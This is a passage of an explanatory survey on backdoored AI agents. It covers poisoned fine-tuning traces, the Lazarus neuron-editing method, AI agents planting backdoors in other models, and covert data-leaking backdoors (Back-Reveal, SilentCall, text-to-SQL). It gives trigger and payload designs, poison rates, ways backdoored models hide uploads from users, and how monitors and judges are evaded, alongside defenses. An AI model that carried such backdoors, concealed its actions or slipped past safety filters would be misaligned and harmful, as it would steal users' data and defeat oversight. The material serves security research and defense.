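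The other approach used a GPT-5 model to judge each action. On the web tasks, GPT-5 mini caught every attack with no false alarms, while the larger GPT-5 caught only 29%. On customer service, GPT-5 mini caught none and wrongly flagged 89% of harmless actions. Newer models may do better, but sending data to another system is a normal part of many jobs, so a judge needs the user's request to tell whether a particular transfer is part of the task.

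### Long coding tasks

Coding tasks can take longer than customer-service or shopping tasks, which are fairly short. A coding agent may read dozens of files, run tests, and revise its plan many times before it finishes, often with shell access throughout. In *Trained to betray*, a Microsoft security post of 12 November, Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues (2026) warn that poisoned datasets and poisoned checkpoints can both lead to remote code execution through such agents. Three of them also contributed to *Kerkoporta* (Syros, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026), which reports a detailed experiment with poisoned checkpoints.

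The attacker in that experiment fine-tunes an open-weight model and publishes it, but does not control who downloads it or which harness they use. The trigger is a fixed keyword in something the agent reads, such as a file in a code repository. The payload is a structured tool call, a data object that names a tool and supplies its arguments in the format the harness requires. In older agents, including those in *BadAgent*, the model wrote its actions as ordinary text, and each framework interpreted them differently. Modern harnesses accept similar structured calls, so one backdoor is more likely to work in several products.

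Syros and colleagues tested three payloads, each attacking a different security property. One deleted everything in the working folder, which attacks availability. Another changed a shell start-up file so that every later command was sent to the attacker, which breaches confidentiality. The third let the attacker connect to the machine and control it, which the researchers class as a breach of integrity. The deletion ends the task, while the other two payloads run alongside the legitimate work.

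#### Planting the backdoor

The researchers used Qwen3.5 models with 4 and 9 billion parameters, small enough to run on ordinary local hardware. They collected about 2,400 correct solutions to coding tasks from a much larger Qwen model working in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They made poisoned copies of some of these and paired each with a matching copy that had neither trigger nor payload. Training on these pairs taught the models to respond to the keyword and ignore its context.

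Their poison rate, ρ, is the number of poisoned traces divided by the number of original clean ones. Because each poisoned trace brings a clean partner with it, the share of poison in the whole training set is lower:

share = ρ / (1 + 2ρ)

A rate of 50% therefore means about 1,200 poisoned traces, or 25% of the training set, and a rate of 25% means about 600, or 17%.

The table shows how often the payload ran and had its intended effect in five popular GitHub repositories that were not in the fine-tuning data.

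| Payload | 4B, ρ = 25% | 4B, ρ = 50% | 9B, ρ = 25% | 9B, ρ = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete the working folder | 63.4% | 84.4% | 49.2% | 94.0% |
| Leak later commands | 32.7% | 94.8% | 58.4% | 84.1% |
| Open remote access | 44.3% | 89.7% | 57.9% | 89.0% |

On tasks similar to the training data, success was at least 85.9% at both rates. Without the trigger, the payload almost never appeared, except that the 9B model at the higher rate produced the remote-access payload in 5% of tests, all in one repository.

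At poison rates of 10% or less, the command-leaking payload never worked in the unfamiliar repositories, although it sometimes worked on familiar tasks. *Malice in Agentland* measured its 1% and 2.5% results on tasks from the same websites and the same shop as the training data. Its backdoor did carry over from shop tasks to airline tasks, but in a model trained at a 50% poison rate. A low poison rate may therefore produce a backdoor that works mainly on familiar tasks, though the comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments differ in models, triggers and task length. Such a backdoor could still be enough against a company that fine-tunes an agent on examples of the job it will do.

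The poisoned traces also had to include reasoning, which modern models write out before they act. The researchers added short passages in which the model acknowledged the trigger and then the payload. Without them, the attack's success rate in unfamiliar repositories fell from 94.8% to 1.0% for the 4B model and from 84.1% to zero for the 9B model. The older *BadAgent* method, which has no such passages, did equally badly when the researchers adapted it to these models.

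Defenders could catch this attack by reading the agent's reasoning, or having another model read it, and looking for the acknowledgement. This defense may stop working, because Syros and colleagues suggest combining their technique with one from earlier work that trained a model to produce an attacker's output while its written reasoning looked harmless.

#### Hiding the damage to performance

Fine-tuning on the poisoned set made the models worse at coding. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software issues, the 4B model's score fell from 42.9% to 38.1% and the 9B model's from 54.3% to 47.4%. The poison may not be the main cause, since small coding models lost about five points after fine-tuning on clean data in other work that Syros and colleagues cite. Whatever the cause, the lower scores might lead users to choose a better model.

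The researchers therefore added a short round of reinforcement learning on ordinary coding tasks. After 12 steps, the 4B model scored 40.9% on SWE-bench Verified and 35.6% on TerminalBench-Lite, a set of terminal tasks on which the original model scored 31.0%. The backdoor's success rate rose from 94.8% to 96.2%.

The 9B model recovered less than the researchers' summary implies. After 22 steps of reinforcement learning, it scored 47.3% on SWE-bench Verified, no better than before and seven points below the original model. The claim that it recovered depends on excluding runs that hit the time limit, which users would experience as failures. Without those runs, it scored 57.9% against the original's 59.2%. The original models also received no extra reinforcement learning, so the 4B model's higher score on terminal tasks doesn't show that a poisoned model can beat an equally well-trained clean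 one. But an attacker only has to beat the models that people would otherwise download.

Boisvert and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, but argued that reinforcement learning based on finished tasks would not remove a backdoor that leaves those tasks intact. Such training did not remove the backdoor from the *Kerkoporta* models, but it was brief and used only 100 to 200 tasks.

#### Moving between harnesses

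The backdoor worked best in Claude Code, the source of the poisoned traces. In one comparison, the same payload succeeded there in 97.0% of tests with the 4B model and 91.0% with the 9B model. In Pi, an open-source harness, the rates were 74.0% and 77.0%. They were lowest in Codex CLI, at 37.3% and 63.0%, probably because Codex expects shell commands in a different form.

An attacker can also confine a backdoor to one harness. Syros and colleagues trained a version that required both the keyword and a tool that Claude Code offers and other harnesses lack. When both were present, the payload succeeded in 62.8% of tests on the 4B model and 95.0% on the 9B model. The payload never succeeded when the researchers removed the tool or switched to the Pi harness, even with the keyword present. A test in a simplified harness that lacks the tool would therefore miss the backdoor, even with the correct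 keyword. Syros and colleagues advise testing a model in the harness it will use, along with sandboxing, least privilege (giving the agent only the permissions its task needs) and checking where the model came from.

AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel* describes a backdoor that works without a keyword planted in the victim's files. The models were trained to fix security flaws correctly in any project, but to add one extra line when the code came from the Linux kernel. They recognised the kernel from its file paths and coding style, and were trained not to react to other operating-system kernels. The added line only printed a message, but a harmful one would reach its victims through the software, after the agent had finished and even if the agent had no network access. A review of the agent's changes would be the natural place to catch it.

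### What a company exposes

An attacker can poison traces directly only if a company accepts a few hundred bad examples. A company takes this risk when it buys traces from a vendor or downloads a public collection, and largely avoids it by training only on its own staff's work. *AI Integrity* (2026) describes how attackers could also exploit user feedback, by provoking bad answers from a model and rating them highly, so that a developer who trains on the ratings gradually shifts the model's behaviour. It is unclear whether ratings alone could teach a model to make an exact tool call.

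An attacker who poisons the teacher's surroundings doesn't need access to the dataset, but the teacher must encounter the injected text and follow it, and the recording must then pass any filters. Suppose that the teacher follows one injection in four and the filters keep half of the resulting examples. The attacker would need 3,600 encounters to get 450 poisoned examples. On the open web, that could mean controlling many pages that the teacher happens to visit. It could be much easier to reach that number by compromising a single tool that the teacher uses in every task. Companies can reduce this exposure by recording in a closed copy of the environment and blocking outside connections that the tasks don't need.

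An attacker can publish a tampered checkpoint without any access to the victim. They can choose any poison rate, and a small group could obtain the hardware. Syros and colleagues fine-tuned each model on one data-centre processor and used four for the reinforcement learning. Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) covers editing neurons directly, which needs no fine-tuning. The difficulty is getting people to use the model. Haryati and Zychlinski expect an attacker to offer a fine-tuned model that looks popular on a public hub. They also cite research on backdoored adapters, which are small files of weight changes that people merge into other models and upload again. A company may therefore run a model derived from several others and know only who published it last.

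If the company trains on traces, it can first inspect every recorded action and discard what it doesn't trust, but if it downloads a fine-tuned model, it usually has only the weights and the publisher's description. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) recommends signing and recording both weights and training data so that a platform can verify which checkpoint it is running. That would reveal whether someone had swapped the file after publication. But as *Agents of Chaos* (2026) points out, such records do not establish that a model behaves safely, and an honest publisher could sign a checkpoint without knowing that someone had poisoned the traces used to train it.

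## A command planted by editing fewer than ten neurons

Poisoned web pages and poisoned traces only work if someone trains a model on them. An attacker who can write to a finished checkpoint can instead set the relevant weights directly. Zeng and colleagues announced a method for this, called Lazarus, on 10 November 2026. It changes only a handful of neurons in the model's last layer. The attacker needs some recorded agent sessions to fit the edit, but can produce them by running the model, so the attack requires no influence over anyone's training data.

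### What the edited neurons do

A language model represents each token of its input as a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector and adds something to it. After the last layer, the model scores every token in its vocabulary by how well the final vector matches a vector stored for that token. The tokens with the highest scores are the most likely to come next.

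Each layer contains thousands of neurons. Nemotron-Terminal-8B, an NVIDIA model built for terminal work, has more than 12,000 in its last layer. A neuron in these models has three sets of weights. The gate weights g determine which patterns it responds to, the up weights u scale the response, and the down weights d determine what it adds to the vector. For an incoming vector h, the neuron adds

silu(g · h) × (u · h) × d

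where silu(z) = z / (1 + e^(−z)). This function is close to zero when z is strongly negative and close to z when z is strongly positive. A neuron can therefore add almost nothing for most inputs and a great deal for inputs that match its gate. In the last layer, the addition goes almost straight into the scoring of tokens, so suitable down weights can make one particular token win. Earlier layers have also gathered information from the whole context into h by then, which lets a gate respond to a word that appeared much earlier.

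Lazarus edits dormant neurons, which Zeng and colleagues define as neurons that can be switched off with hardly any change to the model's predictions on ordinary inputs. They measure the change with KL divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. In both Nemotron and Qwen3.6-27B, they could switch off 128 last-layer neurons together and keep the average divergence below 0.001. The attack uses far fewer neurons, about one for each token of the command.

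Suppose the command is four tokens long. The first neuron's gate opens when the trigger is in the context and the command has not yet begun. The neuron raises the score of the first token, and the model writes that token. The token then becomes part of the input, and the second neuron's gate opens only when the trigger and the first token are both present. The third and fourth neurons raise the scores of the last two tokens in the same way. Once the command is complete, all four gates stay shut and the model returns to its usual predictions.

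An attacker can calculate the new weights without training, but the result may disturb the model's normal behaviour. In one Nemotron test, the calculated edit caused an average divergence of 2.82 on ordinary inputs. Training only the edited neurons for 500 short steps reduced it to 0.0022.

They also prove that P neurons are enough for a command of P tokens under certain conditions. The main one for protecting normal behaviour is that a flat boundary must separate the vectors that triggered inputs produce from those that ordinary inputs produce. If switching off the chosen neurons causes an average divergence of at most κ, then the edit changes the probability of any given next token by an average of at most

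√(κ/2) + ε

where the attacker can make ε as small as they like. With κ = 0.001, the first term is about 2.2 percentage points. This guarantee covers only the ordinary inputs included in the calculation, which can't include everything a deployed agent might read.

The researchers trained simple classifiers on the vectors entering the last layer to test whether such a boundary exists in practice. The classifiers identified triggered inputs with more than 96% accuracy in all three models tested. But classifiers given only the text before the trigger also did better than chance, so the vectors partly reflect the kind of task in which the trigger tends to appear. An edit fitted to these vectors might respond to the task as well as to the trigger.

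### How often the command appeared

The main tests used a harmless command that printed a marker. The table shows the results when the trigger appeared during the task, in the agent's own text or a tool's output. Success is the share of triggered sessions in which the model's predictions contained the whole command.

| Model | Edited neurons | Example sessions | Success | Divergence on ordinary inputs |
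|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% | 0.0180 |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% | 0.0022 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% | 0.0026 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% | 0.0024 |

Of the 23 Nemotron examples, seven contained the trigger and 16 did not. Adding more examples mainly reduced the disturbance to ordinary predictions in Nemotron, but mainly raised the success rate in Qwen. Neither model produced the command without the trigger in more than 2,000 test sessions each.

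Nemotron's test was also easier, because the researchers fitted and tested its edit with a single agent harness, while the Qwen and Gemma tests included a harness absent from the fitting data. The Qwen edit scored 98.2% on validation sessions, which resembled the fitting data more closely than the final test did, and 83.7% in the final test. For Gemma-4-31B-IT, a Google model, validation success was 98.7% with the trigger in the user's request and 100% with the trigger later in the session. Those figures may be similarly optimistic. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports success rates between 51% and 99.5% for the tuned edits on Qwen and Gemma, depending on the setup.

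The researchers measured all these rates on recorded sessions, supplying the earlier tokens of the command and checking whether the model predicted the next one. They also let the edited Nemotron write its own replies. It then produced the command in 98.9% of sessions with the trigger in the request and 98.7% of those where the trigger came later. In the second setup, it also produced the command in 0.14% of trigger-free sessions, or about three out of 2,169. A short round of testing would probably miss a fault that rare. But a company running 10,000 similar sessions a day would get about 14 stray commands daily, and could discover the backdoor from its logs.

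The choice of triggers limits what the tests show about a stealthy attack. To get enough data, Zeng and colleagues picked strings that occurred in about half of the agent sessions, such as "yml" for Nemotron and "django" for Qwen. A backdoor that fired that often would soon be noticed, so an attacker would want a rarer trigger, like the future date in the paper's opening example. The researchers report no tests of strings that nearly match a trigger, so it is unclear how reliably an edited model would distinguish one date from the next.

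#### From text to a tool call

The command in the main tests was bare text, not a tool call that a harness would run. A separate experiment on Qwen edited 60 neurons to produce complete tool calls that would delete a decoy folder, so the figure of fewer than ten applies to a short, fixed piece of text. The researchers fitted the edit on 15 agent formats, with 36 or 37 triggered examples of each, and tested it on recorded sessions from three harnesses.

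The edited model predicted the whole call correctly in 74.8% of triggered sessions with mini-swe-agent and 26.2% with terminus-2, whose formats were both in the fitting data. With swe-agent, whose format was not, the rate was 40.0% (22 of 55 sessions). In 88 of the 96 terminus-2 failures, every token of the command was right and the error was in the surrounding punctuation and fields. An attacker who knows which harness the victim uses could concentrate on its format and might do considerably better, but someone who publishes a checkpoint for anyone to download doesn't know which harness a victim will use.

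The full attack has been demonstrated at least once. The Hacker News describes a researcher's walkthrough in which a Nemotron model with ten edited neurons was repairing a web server. It worked normally for three turns, until the server returned a connection error. The model then output a command that downloaded a script and ran it with full administrator rights inside the test container. This shows that the steps can work together, but not how often they do.

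#### Benchmark scores after the edit

The original Qwen solved 41 of 88 tasks on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, while two edited versions, one for each kind of trigger, solved 37 each. Each model attempted each task only once, so the gap could be due to chance. On problems from the 2025 AIME, an American mathematics competition, average accuracy fell from 61.7% to 57.5% in one version and 60.4% in the other. On the 2026 problems, accuracy barely changed. A user who saw only these scores would have no reason to suspect an edited model, but inspecting its weights can reveal the edit.

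### What one command gives away

Zeng and colleagues argue that the scale of the attack depends on the agent's permissions. If a coding agent on a developer's laptop has a shell, stored credentials and unrestricted internet access, the downloaded script can read the source code and copy API keys, the SSH keys that open other machines, and the tokens for cloud and code-hosting accounts, then send them all to the attacker. The attacker may then be able to use the code-hosting token to change software that colleagues and customers install, or the cloud token to read stored data or delete backups. People also use open-source agents such as OpenClaw and Hermes Agent for messages and personal finances, so an attacker could gain access to those too.

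The script can also inspect the machine and adapt to what it finds, so the attack can vary between machines even though the command in the weights is fixed. An approval prompt may not help much, because it shows the user a single line that may look like an ordinary installation step, and the harness shows no further prompts for each thing the script does.

An attacker who steals credentials, such as a cloud key, can use them from their own computer, outside any sandbox around the agent, for as long as they remain valid. Replacing the checkpoint would remove the backdoor, but the attacker would still have the credentials.

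The size of the edit matters more if the agent cannot reach the attacker's server, because the edited neurons must then produce the whole attack. A command that deletes a folder is short enough, but a program that searches for particular files and alters them would need many more neurons. Restricting outbound traffic, which Microsoft recommends along with narrower permissions, therefore makes a small edit less useful to an attacker.

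### Who could change the weights

The main limit on Lazarus is that an attacker must modify the checkpoint before the victim deploys it, or persuade the victim to deploy a modified one. The easiest way is to publish a modified model. Many people run copies of open-weight models that someone else has fine-tuned, merged or quantised (stored at lower precision to save memory). Anyone can upload such a copy, but they then have to attract users, as with the poisoned checkpoints in the *Kerkoporta* experiment.

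An employee of a model developer with write access could alter the weights shortly before release, and the edit would reach every customer without the employee having to attract users. Outsiders may be able to get the same access. *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (Pogorelec, 2026) relays Microsoft's warning that a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system could be enough, so a company that trains its own model is also exposed. Microsoft has not seen attackers use the technique.

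Intruders with this much access have simpler options. Bureau of AI's *Suspected North Korean hackers rigged victims' Anthropic Claude Code* summarises a report by Google's threat researchers on break-ins at cryptocurrency organisations in North America and Europe. The intruders entered internal code repositories and changed Claude Code's configuration files so that it downloaded malware, without altering the model. The case shows that attackers do reach the systems around coding agents, and that they may not need to edit neurons once there.

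Editing the weights would still give an attacker some advantages. A colleague can read a changed configuration file and see what it does, but nobody can do that with billions of weights. The edit is also copied with the checkpoint to machines the attacker has never entered, and it could remain after the company has fixed the security hole that let the attacker in. But the company will detect the edit if it stored the clean checkpoint's cryptographic hash where the attacker can't alter it and checks the hash before loading the model. This check won't catch an insider who edits the weights before anyone records the hash.

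### The skill an attacker needs

Weight editing used to require a good understanding of a model's internals. According to Zeng and colleagues, Claude Code, running Opus 4.5, discovered the core idea of Lazarus in February 2026, which is that an attacker can edit dormant neurons one by one and chain them to write a command. They call the discovery autonomous, but also say it resulted from a targeted use of the tool, and they then spent months formalising and testing it. This is good evidence that an AI agent can supply the central insight, but not that someone without the researchers' expertise could have produced the finished attack at that time.

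Newer models can do much more of the work. In *TrojanMaxxing*, Dabholkar, Patel and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Mythos 5.2 agents plant backdoors in five vision-language models, which take images as well as text. The agents used weight-space programming, in which an AI model directly reads and rewrites another model's weights. The technique also has benign uses. *Autonomous Parameter Surgery* (2026) cites work that repaired reasoning loops in a small Qwen model by changing 0.016% of its weights.

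In *TrojanMaxxing*, each agent had to design both the trigger and the edit. The instructions ruled out training, and without internet access the agent could not look up published attacks. It could run the target model on a small set of sample images and submit candidate edits to a program that returned only overall scores. The trigger was a pattern in the image too faint for a person to notice.

Three of the target models judge whether images are safe. With the pattern added, they passed 93% to 100% of the images they would otherwise have flagged. The other two read text in images, and gave the attacker's chosen answer in 78% to 100% of cases when the pattern was present. Performance on images without the pattern hardly changed. Seven of the eight runs succeeded, each costing $9.80 to $29.12 in model fees. Anthropic's safety filter stopped the other. The researchers had presented the job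 as harmless weight editing, which may be why the filter did not stop more runs.

None of these models controlled any tools, so the experiment did not produce an agentic backdoor. But for two of the image checkers, the payload was a complete structured record with a rating, a category and a reason. The agents planted it by giving inactive neurons one output token each, which is close to the method in Lazarus. A tool call is also a structured record, so planting one in a single known format may not be much harder, though Dabholkar and colleagues did not try it.

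When the researchers quantised the altered models, several lost the backdoor and also stopped working properly on clean images, while the unedited models still worked. A user who quantised one of these altered models would probably discard it as broken. Zeng's team reports no equivalent test for Lazarus, nor any test of whether its edits survive further fine-tuning, which a company might well do after downloading a model.

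The price of under $30 excludes the researchers' own preparation and the computer, which had a data-centre processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. The researchers wrote the detailed instructions, the editing tools and the scoring program, but they have published the full prompt, so the next person could reuse it. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) tested five language models as editors and gave them less help. They worked from plain-language instructions and could neither run the target model nor see data from its task. Some still succeeded, in one case by changing only six weights. The target models were small and classified digits, pictures or news stories, so the results provide little evidence about planting a command in an agent.

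These experiments suggest that an attacker may need little or no knowledge of how neural networks work, if not now, then soon. They would still need write access to a company's checkpoint or a way to make people download a modified one, and an AI agent can't give them either. They would also have to choose a trigger that will occur at the victim's organisation but not in its tests. The reduced need for expertise may therefore matter most for people who already have access, such as a disgruntled engineer who has never trained a model, or an intruder who has only a few hours before someone notices the break-in.

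## Agents with network access that send out stored data

An agent with network access can leak data without running any of the attacker's code. In *The Mole in the Model*, Kaplan (2026) built a small example around an imaginary drug company. The assistant behaved normally until a researcher mentioned confidential results. It then used its authorized email tool to send the results to an outsider, and gave the researcher a helpful answer.

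The software company Red Hat (2026) reproduced the demonstration with a Qwen model of half a billion parameters. Training took about six minutes on a desktop graphics card and used 270 examples, of which 130 contained the covert email. The others taught ordinary behaviour, including legitimate emails to colleagues, so that the model responded to the topic and not just to the presence of an email tool. In the published test, the two prompts with confidential data set off the leak and the two without it did not, but four prompts are too few to estimate a success rate. Kaplan's employer and Red Hat both sell products that they recommend against this threat, but Kaplan has published the model and code for others to test.

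Security engineers often warn against giving an agent private data, untrusted input and a way to send data out, all at once. Kaplan points out that a tampered model can leak the data without untrusted input.

The hidden behaviour was in a 35-megabyte adapter. Red Hat warns that one setting in vLLM, a popular program for serving models, lets anyone who can reach the server load an adapter, use it and then unload it. Someone who inspected the model afterwards would find only the clean version. The setting is off by default and meant for development, but companies sometimes copy it into live systems.

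### Back-Reveal: a leak inside a search request

In *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data*, Zhang and Pei (2026) tested a more elaborate attack, Back-Reveal, on larger models. It targets agents whose session memory stores details such as the user's name, location and email address from earlier conversations. The attacker publishes a model as a specialist assistant for some group of people and runs a server that resembles an ordinary search or documentation service.

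The trigger consists of one to five words that this group naturally uses. For live streamers, one trigger was the names of a recording program and a streaming site. For people caring for a relative with Alzheimer's disease, one was the name of a common drug. The words can appear anywhere in a question, so users supply the trigger when they ask for the help the model is advertised as giving.

When the trigger appears, the model first calls the memory tool to look up the user's details. It then runs a normal web search and, at the same time, requests a page from the attacker's server, with the user's details encoded in the page's web address. In a log, this request looks much like the search, and many agent interfaces shorten long addresses. The model then answers the question.

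Zhang and Pei fine-tuned three open-weight models of 7, 12 and 20 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral and OpenAI families. They used 125,000 triggered examples for each of three subjects, far more than the other fine-tuning attacks needed. The models made the memory lookup and then contacted the attacker's server in 94.3% to 98.8% of triggered tests. Longer triggers worked slightly better. The models' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%.

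This success rate is based on the sequence of calls, not on whether the encoded details were correct. The model has to do the encoding itself, one piece of text at a time, and a small model could make mistakes.

One-word triggers caused false activations on about 1% of 5,000 general requests, and longer triggers on at most 0.3%. These requests were not about the target subjects, though. A company testing a streaming assistant would ask it about streaming, and could set off the backdoor within a few questions. The testers would still miss the leak if they read only the answers.

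#### How the leak could grow over a conversation

The attacker's server also sends back a page, which the agent reads as a search result. The attacker can use this page to get the user to reveal details that are not yet in memory. A direct instruction to ask for the user's location might look suspicious, so Zhang and Pei trained another model to write useful advice that contains a hint, such as a remark that connection quality varies by provider and region. The agent then asks the user for their provider and region. The page also contains fresh trigger words, which the agent repeats in its answer. These can set off the backdoor on the next turn even if the user's message contains none.

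Many agents filter search results, first by relevance and then for injected instructions. The hinted pages passed the relevance filters in 88.6% of tests. With an instruction filter added, they still passed in 86.7% or 81.2% of tests, depending on the product, compared with 40.3% and 27.1% for pages with direct instructions. Such filters can hinder the later turns but cannot stop the first leak, because they examine search results, which arrive after the data has gone out.

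Zhang and Pei calculated the growth over several turns and did not measure it. They imagined a user profile of ten details and assumed that each successful turn leaks two new ones. A turn succeeds with probability

p = (chance that the backdoor fires) × (chance that the page gets through)

With the stricter filter, p is 0.970 × 0.812, or about 0.79. Five independent turns would therefore leak 2 × 5 × p, or about 7.9 details, close to the 7.8 they report. They call this an upper bound because it assumes a user who answers every question.

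The calculation also assumes that the attack can continue after a failed turn. But if the attacker's page does not get through, neither do the new trigger words, and the backdoor may stay silent from then on. If one failure ends the attack, the expected leak is

2 × (p + p² + p³ + p⁴ + p⁵)

or about 5.2 details. Zhang and Pei give a formula of this kind for users who may lose interest, but the results they report are higher than the formula produces. The first turn depends on none of this. If the memory already holds a home address or a medical history, a single request can carry it out.

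### SilentCall: a trigger that waits for a date

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) used the calendar year as the trigger. The payload was a shell command that uploaded the machine's environment variables, which often include passwords and access keys, to the attacker's online storage. Unlike the email and search attacks, this one needed code execution. The same timing and concealment could probably work with other tools, but the researchers did not test any.

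They generated more than 9,000 conversations in which an assistant completes software tasks, and used 3,181 of them for training. They made a clean copy and a poisoned copy of each. The system message, which contains the developer's instructions, gave a year before 2026 in the clean copy and 2026 in the poisoned one. The poisoned copy also included the upload, placed after the command that the user's task required. The copies were otherwise identical, including the assistant's later replies.

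The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on both copies. When the system message gave the year as 2026, the models attempted the upload on 99.6% to 99.9% of requests. In 95% to 97% of those cases, they also made the call the user needed. When the system message gave an earlier year, they attempted the upload on at most 0.6% of requests. Models trained only on the clean copies never attempted it.

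To find out how many poisoned examples the attack needs, the researchers trained 161 versions of the smaller model. The backdoor never reached 90% success with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, but often did with about 1,000 or more. The proportion of poisoned examples in the training set did not predict success. The threshold is specific to this setup, since Boisvert and colleagues needed only 100 poisoned traces for their customer-service agent. Clean examples helped keep the backdoor from firing without its trigger. When there were at least as many clean examples as poisoned ones, 31 of 36 working backdoors fired on no more than 2% of requests without the trigger, compared with only 7 of 27 when poisoned examples outnumbered clean ones.

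Someone who unknowingly fine-tunes a model on a poisoned dataset can't tell whether it has learned the backdoor from the training loss, the usual measure of how well a model fits its examples. Four runs on identical data ended with almost the same loss, but the attack's success rate ranged from 23% to 99.7%.

#### Why the user sees nothing wrong

At the models' most predictable setting, none of their replies mentioned the upload. The models learned to leave it out because each poisoned example kept the reply from a conversation in which no upload had happened. The researchers had not rewarded silence. When they showed an untampered model the same upload and its result, it mentioned the upload in more than 90% of its replies. The experiment shows that ordinary fine-tuning is enough to conceal the call reliably, although the same team had argued earlier, in *Sleeper Cell* (2026), that an attacker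 would need reinforcement learning.

Untampered models can also leave actions out of their replies. *What Did You Do Behind My Back?!* distinguishes prompt injections whose effects the agent reports from those it carries out while giving a normal answer. In *ContextLeak* (2026), the attacker publishes a malicious tool that gets an untampered agent to include its conversation in a tool call. An unexplained transfer is therefore a reason to examine the agent's tools and the pages it has read, as well as the model.

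#### Why testing before the date fails

If every test uses the current date, a model whose trigger is a future date will pass, however many tasks the testers try. Meanwhile it can gain users and a good reputation, and people who checked every command at first may start to approve commands automatically. When the date arrives, the backdoor can fire in every installation that gives the model the date, without the attacker sending anything.

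Other triggers exploit different gaps in testing. In *MetaBackdoor* (2026), the trigger is the length of the conversation, and a long chat eventually leads the model to put the chat history into a tool call. This happened in only 1% of tests with conversations of under 500 tokens. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) lists organisations, places and political contexts as further possible triggers.

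Testers can look for a date trigger by telling the model that the year is, for example, 2030 and inspecting its tool calls. This can work because a model has no clock of its own and learns the date from text, usually in the system message or a tool's output. In *Ring-0 by Default* (2026), an agent accepted a false time from a tool in all 15 trials, although a false date in a note did not work. Testers should try each year separately, because Pallakonda and colleagues report no tests with 2027 or later, and their models may have learned to respond to 2026 alone.

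Trying every day of the next ten years would take about 3,650 tests, which a company could easily automate. If the trigger combined a date with one of a thousand subjects, the search would take more than three million tests. A simple date trigger also makes the attack easier to detect, because once the year arrives, the agent attempts the upload on nearly every request. Anyone who reads the command log will soon see it, but the agent may already have sent out the passwords on the first request.

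### Catching the extra call

Pallakonda and colleagues found three ways to detect their own attack. Tests of truthfulness and social bias did not reveal it.

The most demanding method compares the weights of a suspect model with those of the original from which it came. For each table of weights, the researchers calculated the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic

D = max |F_suspect(w) − F_original(w)|

where F(w) is the share of weights no larger than w, and the maximum is over all values of w. The largest D was 2.20 times as high for the poisoned 4B model as for a model trained on the clean copies alone, and 1.46 times as high for the 8B model. However, the poisoned models had also trained for about twice as many steps. With the number of steps equal, the ratios fell to 1.95 and 1.25, and the second is below the researchers' own threshold of 1.3. They trained only one clean model of each size,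 so it is unclear how much D varies between clean models. A model hub would also need to know how the publisher trained the suspect model, and a dishonest publisher could lie about that.

A tester who has only the model's weights can probe it by raising the temperature, a setting that makes the model choose unlikely words more often, and giving the model ordinary requests without the trigger. At a temperature of 2.0, the poisoned models attempted the upload on 2.1% to 4.1% of requests. The clean models never attempted it in 12,000 high-temperature trials. The researchers recognised the upload by searching for its destination address, which a real tester would not know. They suggest using a general detector of dangerous calls instead, but have not tested this on other payloads.

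The third method checks each tool call before it runs and needs no access to the weights, so anyone who operates an agent can use it. A small classifier first labels the call safe, warning or critical. If the label is critical, a language model reads the conversation and judges whether the user's request justifies the call. In a test on 10,007 calls, of which 3,181 were uploads, the classifier alone caught every upload but flagged 16.35% of legitimate calls. Adding a 2-billion-parameter judge kept detection at 100% and cut false alarms to 1.73%. At that rate, an agent that makes 200 calls during a long task would still cause three or four false alarms.

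Every upload in that test used the same command in a different conversation, so the 100% result is weak evidence about other payloads. A search request like the one in Back-Reveal could be harder to catch, since research agents routinely contact outside addresses. Zhang and Pei suggest checking requests for long encoded strings and allowing connections only to approved addresses, but tested neither.

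The judge can also fail when the theft resembles the user's task. A smaller judge, with 0.8 billion parameters, approved two uploads that the classifier had correctly flagged. In both conversations, the user was asking about credentials for the same kind of online storage that the attacker used. An attacker could therefore choose a trigger that makes the model send data out only when the user is already working on something similar.

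## Agents with write access to a database

Deleting an agent's sandbox erases most of what the agent did there. A database normally sits outside the sandbox and is designed to retain data, so a bad write remains after the session ends and even after the company replaces the model.

Other programs also act on the new value. A login system, for example, admits whoever the permissions table lists. Many companies keep a live copy of the database on a second machine in case the first fails, but the copy receives the bad write too, usually within seconds. Some fields hold free text, such as customer notes, which the same agent or another one may read weeks later.

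### Backdoors in models that write queries

Most business databases accept commands in SQL, a language for reading and changing tables. A text-to-SQL model turns a user's question into an SQL query, which an application then runs. *On the Security Vulnerabilities of Text-to-SQL Models* (2022), one of the early papers to test backdoors in these models, used whole sentences as triggers. In *TrojanSQL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues used backdoors to override the conditions in a user's query or reveal private data.

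Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your LLM-based Text-to-SQL Models Secure?*, tested four main kinds of harmful query. The triggers were small additions to the user's question, such as unusual punctuation. Two kinds of query cancelled the condition in the question, so the database returned every row instead of the few the user wanted. Another made the database pause, which can keep it too busy to serve anyone else. The fourth, the only one that changed any data, answered the question correctly and then added a second statement that deleted the table.

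The researchers fine-tuned the models on a public set of 7,000 questions with matching queries. When they added about 31 poisoned examples (0.44% of that number), the attack succeeded in 79.4% of triggered tests. This is the study's best-known result, but it comes from a query that leaks rows and doesn't write to the database. For the table-deleting query, the smallest number of poisoned examples they report is 70 (1%), which gave a success rate of 70.7%. Ten times as many examples raised it only to 73.2%.

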